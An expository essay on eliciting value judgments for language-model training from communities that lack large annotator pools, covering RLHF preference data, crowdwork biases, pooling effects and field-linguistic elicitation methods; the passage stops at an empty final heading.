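# Eliciting value judgments from communities that lack large annotator pools

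## What is being collected, and which communities lack annotators?

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. To turn one into an assistant, its developers have to find out which answers people regard as good and which conduct they regard as acceptable. They do this largely by asking. A value judgment is a person's statement that an answer or an act is better, worse, acceptable or wrong. Annotators are the people who supply these judgments for a dataset. Most of them do it as crowdwork, which means small paid tasks that an online platform hands out to many people.

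Crowdwork depends on having many speakers who are online and want the work. Many language communities lack such a pool, so researchers need another way to collect these communities' judgments. Field linguists and anthropologists have long used elicitation with small numbers of people, asking planned questions to obtain judgments that ordinary speech or text may not reveal.

### From a judgment to a trained model

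The best-known way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps, starting from a base model, which can only continue a text. For example, when Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name but then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. First, developers train the base model on sample questions and answers so that it learns to reply. Second, annotators read a prompt with two or more candidate answers and mark the one they think is better. Developers use these records, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would score an answer. Third, developers use the reward model to guide further training of the first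 model.

The reward model gives each answer a single number. To connect these scores with people's choices, developers usually rely on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

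If A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.3, the difference of 1 gives A a probability of about 0.73 of winning a comparison. Equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12.3 and 11.3 would predict the same choices. Lambert points out that a win doesn't make an answer correct, since the annotator may have picked the less bad of two poor answers.

Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the annotator's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, and B, the less likely choice, shifts the scores more.

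The formula doesn't account for who made each choice, so a small community can have little effect on the scores. Suppose speakers of a large language make 990 comparisons of answers A and B and choose A four times out of five, while members of a small community make ten and always choose B. A then wins 792 of the 1,000 comparisons, and the best-fitting score difference is ln(792/208), or 1.34. Without the community's ten judgments, it would be ln 4, or 1.39, which is only 0.05 higher. Developers can address this by recording who made each judgment and fitting separate scores for each group, but they need enough judgments from the group to do so.

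Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, observe that the major public preference datasets either use one annotator per item or merge several people's answers into a single label. They cite an analysis of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Plain error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

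Annotators also cannot choose an answer that nobody shows them. If every candidate reply to the message "I'm struggling with a loss" is secular, someone who would want a religious reply cannot express that preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of 15,000 people in five countries with the output of 21 models. When a model produced four answers to an everyday prompt by independent random sampling, the usual method, the set included one that leaned towards traditional or religious values only 15% of the time on average. Prompting the model to produce all four answers together, and to make them reflect diverse values, raised that figure to 60%.

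Once the reward model is ready, annotators drop out. The language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm alters the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. (Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, but they need the same comparisons.)

People can also supply value judgments as written rules. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles. A model revises its own answers to fit them, and a model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle, which produces preference data without an annotator. A rubric lists weighted criteria for one prompt, and an LLM judge, a language model that replaces a human rater, grades answers against them. Much of the appeal is the price. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about a dollar or more as of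 2026, and one from a model less than a cent. Leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and nobody outside them knows the exact mix of human and model data they use.

Developers also collect evaluation sets, which are questions used to test a model. LLM judges do much of the scoring, but people still have to write the questions and supply the answers that count as true. Writing these sets may be the most realistic way for a small community to contribute, since a handful of people can finish a few hundred test questions. Figures from Zhang and colleagues indicate that so few people cannot produce a preference dataset of the size now customary. HH is an early dataset from Anthropic, PRISM is a later one on value-laden conversations, and Community Alignment is Zhang and colleagues' own.

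| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Share not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 0% |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% |

The non-English part of Community Alignment is in Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi, which each have at least tens of millions of speakers. Zhang and colleagues knew of only one other open multilingual dataset of human preferences, OpenAssistant, which is mostly in English and Spanish.

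### What I prefer, what I think right, what people here expect

An annotator asked "Which answer is better?" might report what she would prefer, what she thinks is right, or what her community expects. Suppose a woman's cousin asks her for a loan that she cannot easily afford. She would prefer to refuse by text message and get it over with, but she thinks the right thing is to visit him and explain. People in her village expect an older relative to deliver the refusal, so that nobody loses face. She can hold all three views without contradicting herself. If she were an annotator choosing among three chatbot replies to someone in her position, one for each course of action, her choice would depend on which question she thought she was answering. The dataset would record only her choice, not the question she had in mind.

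Norm data are records of what people say is expected or acceptable in their community. People in the woman's village would name the older relative, whatever she herself would rather do. Her own belief that she ought to visit her cousin is a moral conviction, and questions about her wishes or local custom will not reliably reveal it. Paid annotators also have the client's wishes to consider. Companies give them detailed instructions, and Lambert lists as an open question whether crowdworkers follow those instructions or their own values.

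Researchers can measure, at least partly, how far apart the answers lie in practice. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would personally do in a series of situations and what would be socially appropriate. Each situation set a custom against a personal preference. For example, one item in the larger collection behind the study offers a choice between tipping 15–20% in an American restaurant and rounding the bill to the nearest dollar.

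Across 4,098 judgments on 63 situations, the gap between answers to the two questions was modest, and its direction varied by country. Participants in Brazil and India gave themselves more latitude than they thought custom allowed. Participants in the United States and South Africa reported following custom more often than they thought appropriate behaviour required. A developer with norm data from one country therefore cannot convert them into preferences using a fixed correction learned in another.

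The same study also found that people agreed with each other least when they judged situations set in their own country. Borah and colleagues connect this with older findings in psychology that people see more variety within their own group and apply simpler schemas to unfamiliar ones. If outsiders are asked about a small community because they are easier to hire, they may well agree with each other and still miss the disagreement within the community.

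These results come from an online platform and from material mainly in English. The study offered only two options per situation and used countries as a proxy for cultures. It did not measure the third answer, what participants thought was morally right. These limits don't make the distinction less useful, but they do mean that the size of the gap in a community of a few thousand people is unknown.

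### Few speakers, few online, few trained or paid

Language technologists call a language "low-resource" when it lacks what their methods need, but they disagree on what that is. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) surveys 150 papers that use the term and finds that their definitions draw on four things: social and political conditions, human and digital resources, artifacts such as datasets and software, and the community's own say in what gets built. Researchers also apply the term to widely spoken languages. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) lists papers that use it for Bengali (228 million speakers), Japanese and even Chinese. It argues that resources exist for languages with millions of speakers, and that researchers should stop complaining and gather them.

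That point is fair for text but weaker for value judgments, because nobody can collect answers from the web to questions that nobody has asked. For value judgments, a definition of a low-resource language has to count people as well as documents. Such a language has little digital text, few labelled datasets and few available annotators, however many people speak it. Annotators can be scarce for quite different reasons.

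Some languages have too few speakers to supply a large annotator pool. About 2,000 of some 300,000 Cherokee people speak Cherokee. Community Alignment used more annotators than Cherokee has speakers, so its design could not be reproduced in Cherokee on any budget. Cherokee still ranks above Kalaallisut in digital support, although Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers and is the official language of Greenland.

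Other communities have speakers, but few of them are online. Several papers in the 2024 survey cite poor access to devices as a reason a language is low-resource. One, on Indigenous languages, adds that elders often hold the knowledge a community values most and may have the least access to the technology. Large volunteer campaigns alone do not solve this, since they tend to reach the diaspora and the well-connected first. Even Quechua, which has millions of speakers, lacks the resources for high-performance language systems.

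Some widely spoken languages have few trained or paid annotators. A paper on Amharic, the survey's example, attributes the problem to a lack of well-annotated datasets, computing resources and expert researchers, not a lack of speakers. Where people do offer to annotate, they may not be paid, which also keeps the pool small.

A language can have all of these problems at once, but each needs a different remedy. Wages and training will enlarge the pool for Amharic. If people are offline, someone has to visit or telephone them. If a language has only a couple of thousand speakers, the method has to work with fewer judgments and extract more information from each.

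### The annotation scarcity paradox

Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, argues that the shortage of annotators is getting worse because the technology is getting better. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026), a review of about ten years of work, describes the friction that arises when the capacity to build language systems outgrows the supply of people able to check them. Up to about 2018, researchers hoped that what a system learned from a large language would carry over to a small one. From 2019, models that handled many languages at once appeared, along with a wave of standard tests. Since 2023, the dominant systems have been ones that write freely, which are harder to judge. A simple automatic measure could roughly check earlier systems, but judging whether a paragraph of advice is fluent, safe, accurate and culturally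 fitting requires more than literacy. It requires a person with a deep command of the language and of the life around it.

Africa provides the main evidence. Of its 2,144 languages, at least 150 have some form of automatic speech recognition. One major benchmark, AfroBench, covers 64. A regional language model serves 20, fewer than one in a hundred. These are separate counts, and a language in one may be missing from the next, so they do not describe a single group that shrinks from stage to stage. The figures for other regions look much the same:

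- In Southeast Asia, the SEACrowd project covers 36 of an estimated 1,300 indigenous languages.
- In South Asia, the benchmark IndicGenBench covers 29 of roughly 800.
- In the Americas, benchmarks for indigenous languages together cover fewer than 25 of more than 1,000.

Marivate acknowledges that the evidence is mostly African, and expects similar patterns elsewhere, in locally distinct forms, without claiming to have shown them. The review is selective and written by a participant in the field. The counts cover the languages included in a system or test, not the number of annotators, and none concerns preference data. Low coverage is also not proof of a shortage of annotators, since a lack of money, text or commercial interest would reduce coverage too.

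*Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) provides more direct evidence from a survey of 81 people working on more than 70 low- and medium-resource languages. Respondents said that fluent speakers are hard or impossible to find on the usual crowdwork platforms, and that researchers rely on personal connections instead. The sample is small and self-selected, but the respondents do the recruiting themselves.

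## How does crowdwork collect value judgments, and what biases does it bring?

Crowdwork collects judgments quickly and in a standard form. Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment's more than 230,000 comparisons in two waves in 2025 that together lasted about six and a half weeks. A researcher writes a task once, and thousands of people complete the same version, usually alone. This independence is useful for studying values, because people at a village meeting may wait for a respected elder to speak and then agree. Another team can repeat the task a year later and compare the results. Ousidhoum and colleagues found that their survey respondents struggled to find speakers on crowdwork platforms, but they still credit the platforms with a process that researchers can standardise, with tests and training for complex tasks.

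A typical project runs through recruitment, screening, instructions, the comparison task, quality checks, agreement filters and aggregation. A small community can lose people or influence at every step.

### Recruitment

Platforms publish little about the languages their workers speak. Yu, Asai and colleagues (2022) made the best count in *Beyond Counting Datasets* by looking up the first languages of 136,884 available workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. English was the first language of 70%. The other 30%, about 41,000 people, had 60 first languages among them, an average of under 700 people per language. Languages with more workers also tended to have more datasets (a correlation of 0.58).

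Prolific has grown since then. *What's New* (Osbourne, 2026), an update on the company's website, reports over 245,000 participants active in the previous 90 days and lists the United Arab Emirates and Singapore among five new countries. An undated summary from Prolific puts the pool at more than 38 countries and more than 80 languages. That is roughly one in ninety of the over 7,000 languages people speak. The language figure includes languages that participants speak in addition to their first, so it isn't comparable with the 2022 count. The summary also doesn't give the number of speakers of each language, which a researcher planning a study needs to know.

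Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform that dataset builders in Yu and colleagues' survey used most, published no worker statistics. So *The Language Demographics of Amazon Mechanical Turk* ran its own census of the languages workers knew, offering paid translation tasks in 100 languages for several months and checking both the translations and the workers' locations. Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the platform's permanent closing date. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls that it once had more than 500,000 registered workers, many of them carers, single parents or people with disabilities who needed work they could do from home.

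People who sign up for crowdwork may differ from their neighbours even where their language is well represented. Abraham, Goel and colleagues observe in *Crowdsourcing Speech Data for Low-Resource Languages from Low-Income Workers* that platforms typically collect speech from urban people who are used to digital technology and whose dialects often differ greatly from those of low-income speakers. Their evidence concerns speech, but a platform that misses rural speakers will also miss their value judgments.

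Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues made an early attempt to correct the skew with *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), collected in late 2023. They found that Prolific's workers outside the United States and Britain were concentrated in Europe and North America, so they set up separate studies for 33 countries, with quotas that gave each world region a similar share. They also added samples matched to the American and British censuses. The 1,500 participants came from 75 countries of birth. Each participant described their background and values in a survey, then held up to six conversations with language models on topics of their choice. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider.

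PRISM also recorded who gave each score, which let Kirk and colleagues show that a ranking of models depends on who does the ranking. Mistral 7B rose seven places when they counted only participants from Africa, and Llama 7B fell seven places when they counted only those from Asia. These models are now obsolete, but the method still applies. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked versions of "Does God exist?", and individuals scored the answers differently even when the prompt was the same.

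PRISM's country quotas brought in people from more places, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people. The dataset shows how individuals differ, but it leaves out communities whose members don't speak English or don't use Prolific.

### Screening and instructions

Platforms and projects can also screen the people who join. According to Osbourne, Prolific puts participants through more than 50 checks before they see a study, including tests of identity, attention and comprehension. A project can then add its own filters.

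For Community Alignment, which is mostly not in English, Zhang and colleagues confirmed that annotators in Brazil, France, Italy and the United States were native speakers of the language they worked in, and assigned those in India to Hindi or English, whichever they knew better. But the instructions were in English in every country. The company that hired the annotators screened them for some English, and they had to explain their choices in English so that its staff could audit them. Zhang and colleagues warn that the results may not represent places where people speak no English, and that requiring English may have kept out people with less education.

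The makeup of the sample supports this. Of the 1,192 annotators in India, 82% had completed at least post-secondary education, 74% were under 35, and 69% were men. Only 4% were 55 or older. Across the project, people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them by video call. About a quarter of the Indian annotators were Dravidian, a group whose languages include Tamil and Telugu, but they could work only in Hindi or English.

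Zhang and colleagues ran the second wave to recruit more people from groups that the first had missed. They also selected subsets of annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries, although they could not balance education. Even this kind of balance helps a small community little, because a sample that mirrors a national population will contain almost nobody from its smallest groups. Indigenous people made up 0.3% of both the 703 Brazilian annotators and the balanced subset of 575, or about two people in each.

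Community Alignment instructed annotators to rely only on their own opinions and to ignore what the company or other people might value. These instructions clearly elicit preferences, so the dataset is a poor source of data on norms. They may also seem odd to someone who would normally discuss a difficult question with relatives before taking a position.

Instructions can also change what participants talk about. In PRISM, participants had two conversations of each of three types. They talked more about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict when asked to discuss something controversial, and more about recipes, travel and popular culture when given no guidance.

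Researchers who supply the prompts also choose the subjects. Community Alignment included 1,146 prompts that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B generated in English and professional translators put into the other languages. The instructions to the model excluded politics, physical and mental health, and human rights, among other subjects. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that data translated from English may not reflect what native speakers want to ask about. A local argument over grazing land or funeral costs is unlikely to appear among such prompts. Annotators also wrote their own prompts after working through the fixed ones, which partly makes up for this limitation.

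### Answers that are too alike

The annotator then reads the candidate answers and picks one. Models usually give similar answers unless prompted to vary them, and Zhang and colleagues tested how much this similarity limits what a model can learn from people's choices.

Zhang and colleagues kept the prompts from PRISM and changed only the candidate answers. The first set came from sampling a single model several times independently. The second was PRISM's original set, from 21 models. For the third, a single model wrote four answers together after being instructed to represent diverse values. An LLM judge then simulated an annotator with one fixed value by always picking the answer closer to that value. The researchers trained a model on those choices and measured how often the judge picked the trained model's answers over the original model's. A win rate of 50% would mean the model had learned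 nothing about the value.

They took the values from research based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. Traditional values emphasise religion and custom, and secular-rational values emphasise reason and social change. Survival values put economic and physical security first, and self-expression values put individual autonomy first. These were the win rates for a small Llama model trained directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers:

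| Value the judge favoured | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Using 21 models helped far less than giving a single model a one-sentence instruction. The judge applied the same value in every column, so the difference comes from the answers available to it. Recruiting more people from a small community would not solve this problem, because they would have to choose from the same narrow set of answers.

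The experiment has limits. A model made the choices, and it agreed with hand-labelled examples 86% of the time on the traditional–secular scale and 78% on the other. The two scales are also very broad. A model can vary its answers only in ways it has learned, so they may still omit the one that people in a particular village would want. Zhang and colleagues still used this method to build their dataset. In the first turn, annotators chose among three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary one, and in later turns all four were varied.

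Choosing a single winner also doesn't record how strongly someone feels. Kirk and colleagues used sliders in PRISM for this reason, although people don't all use a scale in the same way. Xu and colleagues add that direct comparisons tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers. They recommend collecting several kinds of feedback, including ratings and written answers, so that the weaknesses of one kind don't affect the whole dataset.

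### Quality checks and unfamiliar tests

Some crowdworkers guess or cheat, so researchers have good reason to check. Yu and colleagues ran a pilot on Mechanical Turk in which workers judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. They were right 77% of the time in English but only 55.2% of the time in Spanish, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. When asked to translate a sentence without using a translation program, a third of the workers pasted in a program's output.

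Amazon's language qualification cut that share to 7%, but Amazon offered it for only five languages. Yu and colleagues found another filter that could work more widely. They kept only workers whose translations were accepted by native speakers and did not match a program's output, and accuracy rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. The pilot was small and covered only languages with many speakers. Even so, it shows that the same data can contain both careless answers and unusual opinions.

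Projects that collect value judgments cannot score workers against known labels, as researchers can with product reviews, because there is no answer key for questions such as whether a son should contradict his father in public. They have to test something else and hope that it correlates with honest answers.

In Community Alignment, annotators first completed ten training tasks. About 9% of the tasks in this phase were attention tests. In one, the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, and only one reply was an essay. The others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Zhang and colleagues removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests. Auditors also graded the written explanations, and the project removed more than 350 people for repeated failures of one kind or another.

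The essay test seems fair to most people who can read the language. Judging annotators by their written explanations is less clearly fair, because someone may have a good reason for a choice and still express it badly in English. Auditors also looked for signs that annotators had used AI to write their explanations, and someone who used a translation program could easily be suspected of this.

Behavioral Scientist's *Helping Scientists Take Their Research Global* argues more broadly against standard checks. It describes an analysis in which participants with weaker English could fail attention checks and still give good answers to other questions. It also warns against treating several responses from one internet address as a single person cheating, as researchers often do, because mobile operators in parts of Africa and Asia may put hundreds of phones behind one address. Finally, it warns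 against admitting only people with a computer, since fewer than 10% of people have one in some countries.

The article's author founded Besample, a company that recruits study participants in these regions, and co-wrote the analysis of attention checks. Besample has a commercial interest in persuading researchers not to discard its participants' answers. The claim is plausible because trick questions are harder to read in a second language, but it needs an independent test, in participants' own languages, that compares people who fail the checks with people who pass. The point about devices has better independent support. In Aya, a volunteer project with contributors in 119 countries, about 46% of users worked in a phone browser.

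### Noise or information?

When several people judge the same pair of answers, they often disagree. A project treats this disagreement as a fault in the data when it takes the majority's choice, discards pairs with low agreement, or drops annotators who often differ from the rest.

Xu and colleagues trace the habit of treating disagreement as error to the early decades of language technology, when experts labelled things such as parts of speech and researchers assumed that each item had one right answer. Researchers carried this assumption over to crowdwork and to subjects such as hate speech and humour, where it fits much less well. It fits preference data even worse, since two people can reasonably want different things from the same answer.

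There are some good reasons to filter answers. People misread instructions and click the wrong button, and the Mechanical Turk pilot shows how bad unfiltered answers can be. Collecting several judgments for each item costs more. Sometimes a system also has to choose one course of action even when people disagree. Xu and colleagues accept this and suggest copying courts, which issue a single binding ruling but record dissenting opinions.

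Critics of merging annotators' labels mainly object that it hides how divided people were. A model trained on merged labels gets the same reward for a decisive answer whether nearly everyone agreed with it or barely half did. These critics argue for keeping the variation even when it does not improve a model's performance, because it represents what people value. They also call for developers to publish each annotator's choices. HelpSteer2 originally included only the average of five people's scores and later added the individual ones.

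Much of the dispute depends on whether anyone can tell an error from a real difference, which Xu and colleagues concede is still hard in practice. Repeated judgments and stated reasons both help. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, and explanations for 44% of its comparisons. If one annotator in ten rejects an answer, her vote could be a mistake, but an auditor has grounds to keep it if she writes that the answer tells a widow to do something her family would find shameful.

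Members of a small community seldom make up more than one or two of the ten people judging an item, so a view the whole community shares looks like one person's mistake. Researchers can recognise it as shared only when several members judge the same items and the dataset records their community.

### How pooling hides a smaller group

The final step turns many judgments into one result. Suppose that 95% of the comparisons between answers A and B come from a group whose members prefer A 70% of the time. The other 5% come from a group whose members prefer A only 20% of the time. The pooled rate is

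$$0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.675$$

or 67.5%. The smaller group prefers B by four to one, but the pooled data favour A by about two to one.

Nobody could work out the smaller group's view from that figure. The total would be the same if the smaller group never chose A and the larger group chose it 71.1% of the time, or if the smaller group always chose A and the larger group chose it 65.8% of the time. The smaller group's rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, while the larger group's rate would vary by only about five points.

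Majority voting widens the gap. If each vote used five annotators drawn at random from this mixture, A would win about 80% of the votes. If the project then recorded A as the correct answer and dropped annotators who matched the recorded answers less than half the time, over a few dozen comparisons like this one it would remove nearly everyone in the smaller group and hardly anyone in the larger. The pooled rate would then be 70%, and agreement among the remaining annotators would be slightly higher, so the dataset would have improved by the usual measures.

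Kirk and colleagues used PRISM's American sample to simulate what happens when a few people choose a model for everybody. In each run, they drew a group, picked the model it rated highest, and checked how well that model suited the rest. Groups of 100 white participants tended to choose models that served the whole population better on average than those chosen by 100 representative participants, but non-white participants were worse off. Smaller groups were also more likely to pick a model that served people poorly. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with other models in the opening turn.

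If a dataset records each annotator's group, developers can weight the groups differently. Giving the two groups in the example equal weight would put A at 45%, and B would win. Whether 5% of the annotators should have half the say is a political question that statistics can't settle. Weighting also adds no information. If the smaller group's judgments come from two people, a larger weight only gives those two more influence.

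### Volunteers in place of paid workers

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a year-long project that tried to avoid crowdwork platforms altogether. Volunteers wrote and corrected examples in their own languages through a purpose-built website that worked on phones and computers. At first, they had to sign in through Discord, a chat service, but the organisers added Google accounts when they learned that Discord was unavailable or little used in some countries. Instead of wages, contributors earned points on a public leaderboard, which they could filter by language.

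Aya attracted 2,997 registered users and produced 204,114 prompts with answers in 65 languages. Nobody chose between two replies, so these are not preference data. Contributors also rated and edited existing examples, which is closer to a value judgment. The project's main contribution was to show that volunteers could supply original writing in dozens of languages that commercial platforms serve badly.

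Relying on volunteers also skewed the sample. About 68% of registered users were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. India had 346 users, while Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan had one each. These counts are by country of residence, so they may include diaspora speakers who live far from where most people speak the language. Asia supplied 58.8% of contributions and Africa 27.4%. Singh and colleagues don't know why some volunteer networks stayed active to the end and others faded. They suggest that people may have had less time, different beliefs about sharing data, or little faith that the technology would serve their language.

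The organisers had planned for the 101 languages that an existing multilingual model covered, only four of which were from Latin America. Several languages on the list received too few contributions to make the final dataset. Wolof, a West African language, was not on the list, but its speakers contributed so much that the organisers included it. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that a parallel project still trained its language model on only 64 of the dataset's 65 languages, all except Wolof.

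## How do field linguists ask speakers for judgments?

Field linguists work with a few speakers, whom they call consultants, who supply judgments, translations and explanations, often for years. Each consultant gives much more time than contributors to crowdwork platforms or volunteer projects such as Aya, which spread the work among many people.

Pasquereau, in *Semantic elicitation in the field* (2022), describes the routine for Seri, a language of Mexico with about 900 speakers. Most speakers lack the equipment to take part in an online experiment. Pasquereau has worked with 23 of them but has put detailed questions about meaning to only nine. One of the nine, the main consultant, now works full time as a research assistant during each visit. At least six speakers judge every item, and more if they disagree. Matthewson, in *Semantic fieldwork* (2022), works on two Indigenous languages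 of British Columbia, St'át'imcets and Gitksan, which had about 98 and 523 fluent speakers in 2018. A few people do most of the work on each language, and all are over 60.

### Translations, judgments and stories

A new consultant usually starts by translating. The linguist says a word or short sentence in a language they share, and the consultant translates it into their own language. Pasquereau then moves on to acceptability judgments, which are a native speaker's reactions to how a sentence sounds. Speakers need no training to give these. Most English speakers will notice something odd about "Jane ate all the cookies and saved two for later", one of Matthewson's examples.

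In the last and hardest task, the linguist describes a situation and the consultant judges whether a sentence fits it. AnderBois and Henderson (2013), in *Linguistically establishing discourse context*, explain that the situation covers both the facts of the world and the conversation so far. Pasquereau trains consultants with an easy case, in which someone in the village in July is very hot but tells a friend, "I am cold." Consultants say whether the speaker is lying, then judge the same sentence on a windy day in January. They can answer "true", "lie", or "not a lie but could be more specific". The last option lets them mark a sentence as correct but poor, which they could not do with a plain yes or no.

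Pictures and films let a linguist present a situation without suggesting how to describe it. Majid (2012), in *A guide to stimulus-based elicitation*, mentions two famous examples, the "pear story" and the "frog story". Speakers watch or look through a story and then tell it in their own words, so the linguist can compare how different people describe the same events.

Matthewson and Pasquereau both say that a complete piece of data has four parts: the sentence, the situation, the speaker's response to a stated task, and information about the speaker. Preference data often omit who is talking to whom, and where.

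Linguists also record stories and conversation to check what they learn by asking. Some would rely on recordings alone, because they think that planned questions produce artificial answers. Matthewson compares relying on recordings alone to studying gravity by waiting for apples to fall. Meakins, Green and Turpin, in *Understanding Linguistic Fieldwork* (2018), recommend using both methods, and give an example from Warlpiri, an Australian language. A linguist searched about 60,000 lines of text without finding a certain sequence of four pronouns, yet several speakers accepted it when he asked them. Questions can therefore reveal what people could say, even when it is missing from recordings of what they do say. Checking answers against recordings would also work for values. If consultants report that nobody corrects an elder in public, recordings of village meetings might show people doing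 it quite often, in careful words.

### Changing one thing, then asking why

The central technique is to change one feature of a sentence at a time. Meakins and colleagues start with a sentence such as "He hugged her", change it to "He hugged him", and then to "He hugs him". If a linguist changed two features at once and the consultant objected, the linguist couldn't tell which change caused the objection.

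A linguist can vary the sentence while keeping the situation fixed, or vary the situation while keeping the sentence fixed. Matthewson reports a Gitksan example of the first method, in which the host of a shared dinner hopes somebody will bring fry bread and a guest decides to offer. The consultant heard two sentences that differed only in how they expressed the future, much like "I'll bring fry bread" and "I'm going to bring fry bread". The consultant accepted the first as an offer but rejected the second because it only announced a plan.

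Two chatbot answers to the same prompt usually differ in length, tone, content and much else. A reward model can learn which of these differences people care about from thousands of comparisons, but when there are only a few dozen, each comparison has to isolate a single difference.

A speaker's rejection of a sentence is of little use without a reason. One linguist asked a speaker of Hausa, a West African language, about a well-formed sentence meaning that a man called Audu was cooking beans. The speaker rejected it and, when pressed, explained that men don't cook. Someone collecting data on norms would have valued that explanation most. Without the follow-up question, the linguist might have recorded a false rule of grammar. Pasquereau therefore asks for a reason after every "lie" judgment.

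A "yes" needs checking too. Meakins and colleagues warn that the consultant may only be encouraging a struggling learner. They suggest asking the consultant to repeat the sentence, because people tend to repeat a good sentence word for word and correct a bad one.

Pasquereau's most instructive case concerns a Seri verb form for repeated or multiple events. The question was whether a speaker could use it in "Maria wrote a letter", with only one letter. Of the first five people asked, two accepted the sentence and three rejected it. One of the three insisted that the form was only for several letters, whatever situation Pasquereau proposed. One evening, Pasquereau put the question to a group that included two of the objectors. After some thought, somebody suggested a very long letter that Maria wrote in several stages. One objector said "Aaah" and agreed. Over the following days, Pasquereau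 asked four people individually, including that objector, and all four accepted the sentence.

A majority vote among the first five people would have produced the wrong answer. More votes might not have helped, because people lacked a situation in which the sentence made sense.

### Short sessions and repeated questions

This kind of questioning is tiring. Mahmudi, Herce and colleagues point out in *Can a Neural Model Guide Fieldwork?* (2024) that speakers lose attention and interest in long sessions, which lowers the quality of the data. They cite a recommendation to limit elicitation to around 20 hours in total, spread over several sessions. Pasquereau aims for sessions of about an hour, with coffee, snacks and breaks for small talk. Meakins and colleagues advise switching between grammar questions and other work, such as translating stories.

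Pasquereau also mixes items from three or four research questions and shuffles them, so that consultants are less likely to guess what the study is about and adjust their answers. Pasquereau repeats many items in later sessions, sometimes on later trips. Consultants can find this unsettling and wonder if Pasquereau wasn't listening or doesn't trust them, so they need an explanation.

The slow pace also leaves room for unplanned remarks, whereas a crowdworker who has finished the assigned task has no one to tell. At the end of one session about nouns, a consultant stayed behind and offered a sentence about a dusty path. Pasquereau tried a different form of the verb, and the consultant explained that this form would describe a path with dust in separate patches, then drew one. The drawing gave Pasquereau an idea about a set of other verbs that had been puzzling, and the idea was tested in further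 sessions with more people.

### Which language to ask in

A linguist can ask questions in a shared contact language, through an interpreter, or in the language under study. Meakins and colleagues consider using the language under study best practice, but accept that it is often impractical. Some linguists are poor language learners, and some languages survive only among older people whose families use another language at home. According to *The monolingual approach in American linguistic fieldwork*, modern supporters of working entirely in the local language argue strongly for it, but few linguists do it.

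Most field linguists compromise on which language to use. Matthewson works mainly in English, which all the consultants speak fluently. Pasquereau describes the situation in Spanish, and the main consultant then reads out the sentence in Seri. An interpreter lets an outsider begin at once, but then another person chooses the words of every question and answer. Even sharing a language with the speakers can cause offence, because some communities regard their creole as a language for insiders and may think a visitor who uses it is making fun of them.

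The choice of language matters more for value judgments because evaluative words translate badly. In Kriol, an English-based creole of northern Australia, "cheeky" means dangerous. If a developer asked Kriol speakers whether a chatbot's answer was cheeky, they might reasonably think the question was whether it could do harm, not whether it was rude.

Words for morality can differ in less obvious ways. *Immorality East and West* reports three studies, with 609, 480 and 443 participants, in which Chinese people used the word "immoral" for particularly uncivilised behaviour, whereas Westerners linked it more closely to harm. Suppose people in both places think that contradicting a grandfather at dinner is uncivilised but harmless. More of the Chinese group might call it immoral, even though the two groups agree about the act. A dataset that recorded only the translated word would make a difference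 mainly in vocabulary look like a difference in values.

Grammar can also mislead linguists. *Meaning and translation in linguistic fieldwork* (2010) examines words for properties in West Chadic languages, which are spoken mainly in Nigeria. These words turned out to be verbs for coming to have a property, and the translations had obscured this. If a word for "good" worked this way, a linguist could mistake "this has improved" for "this is good".

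The usual safeguard is back translation, in which a different speaker translates the sentence back into the original language. It catches many errors, but it could miss "cheeky", because a Kriol speaker might well use the same word in English. It is safer to avoid the evaluative word. The linguist can describe the scene and ask what the people in it would think, say or do next, rather than ask whether an answer is rude.

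### How far to trust a few judgments

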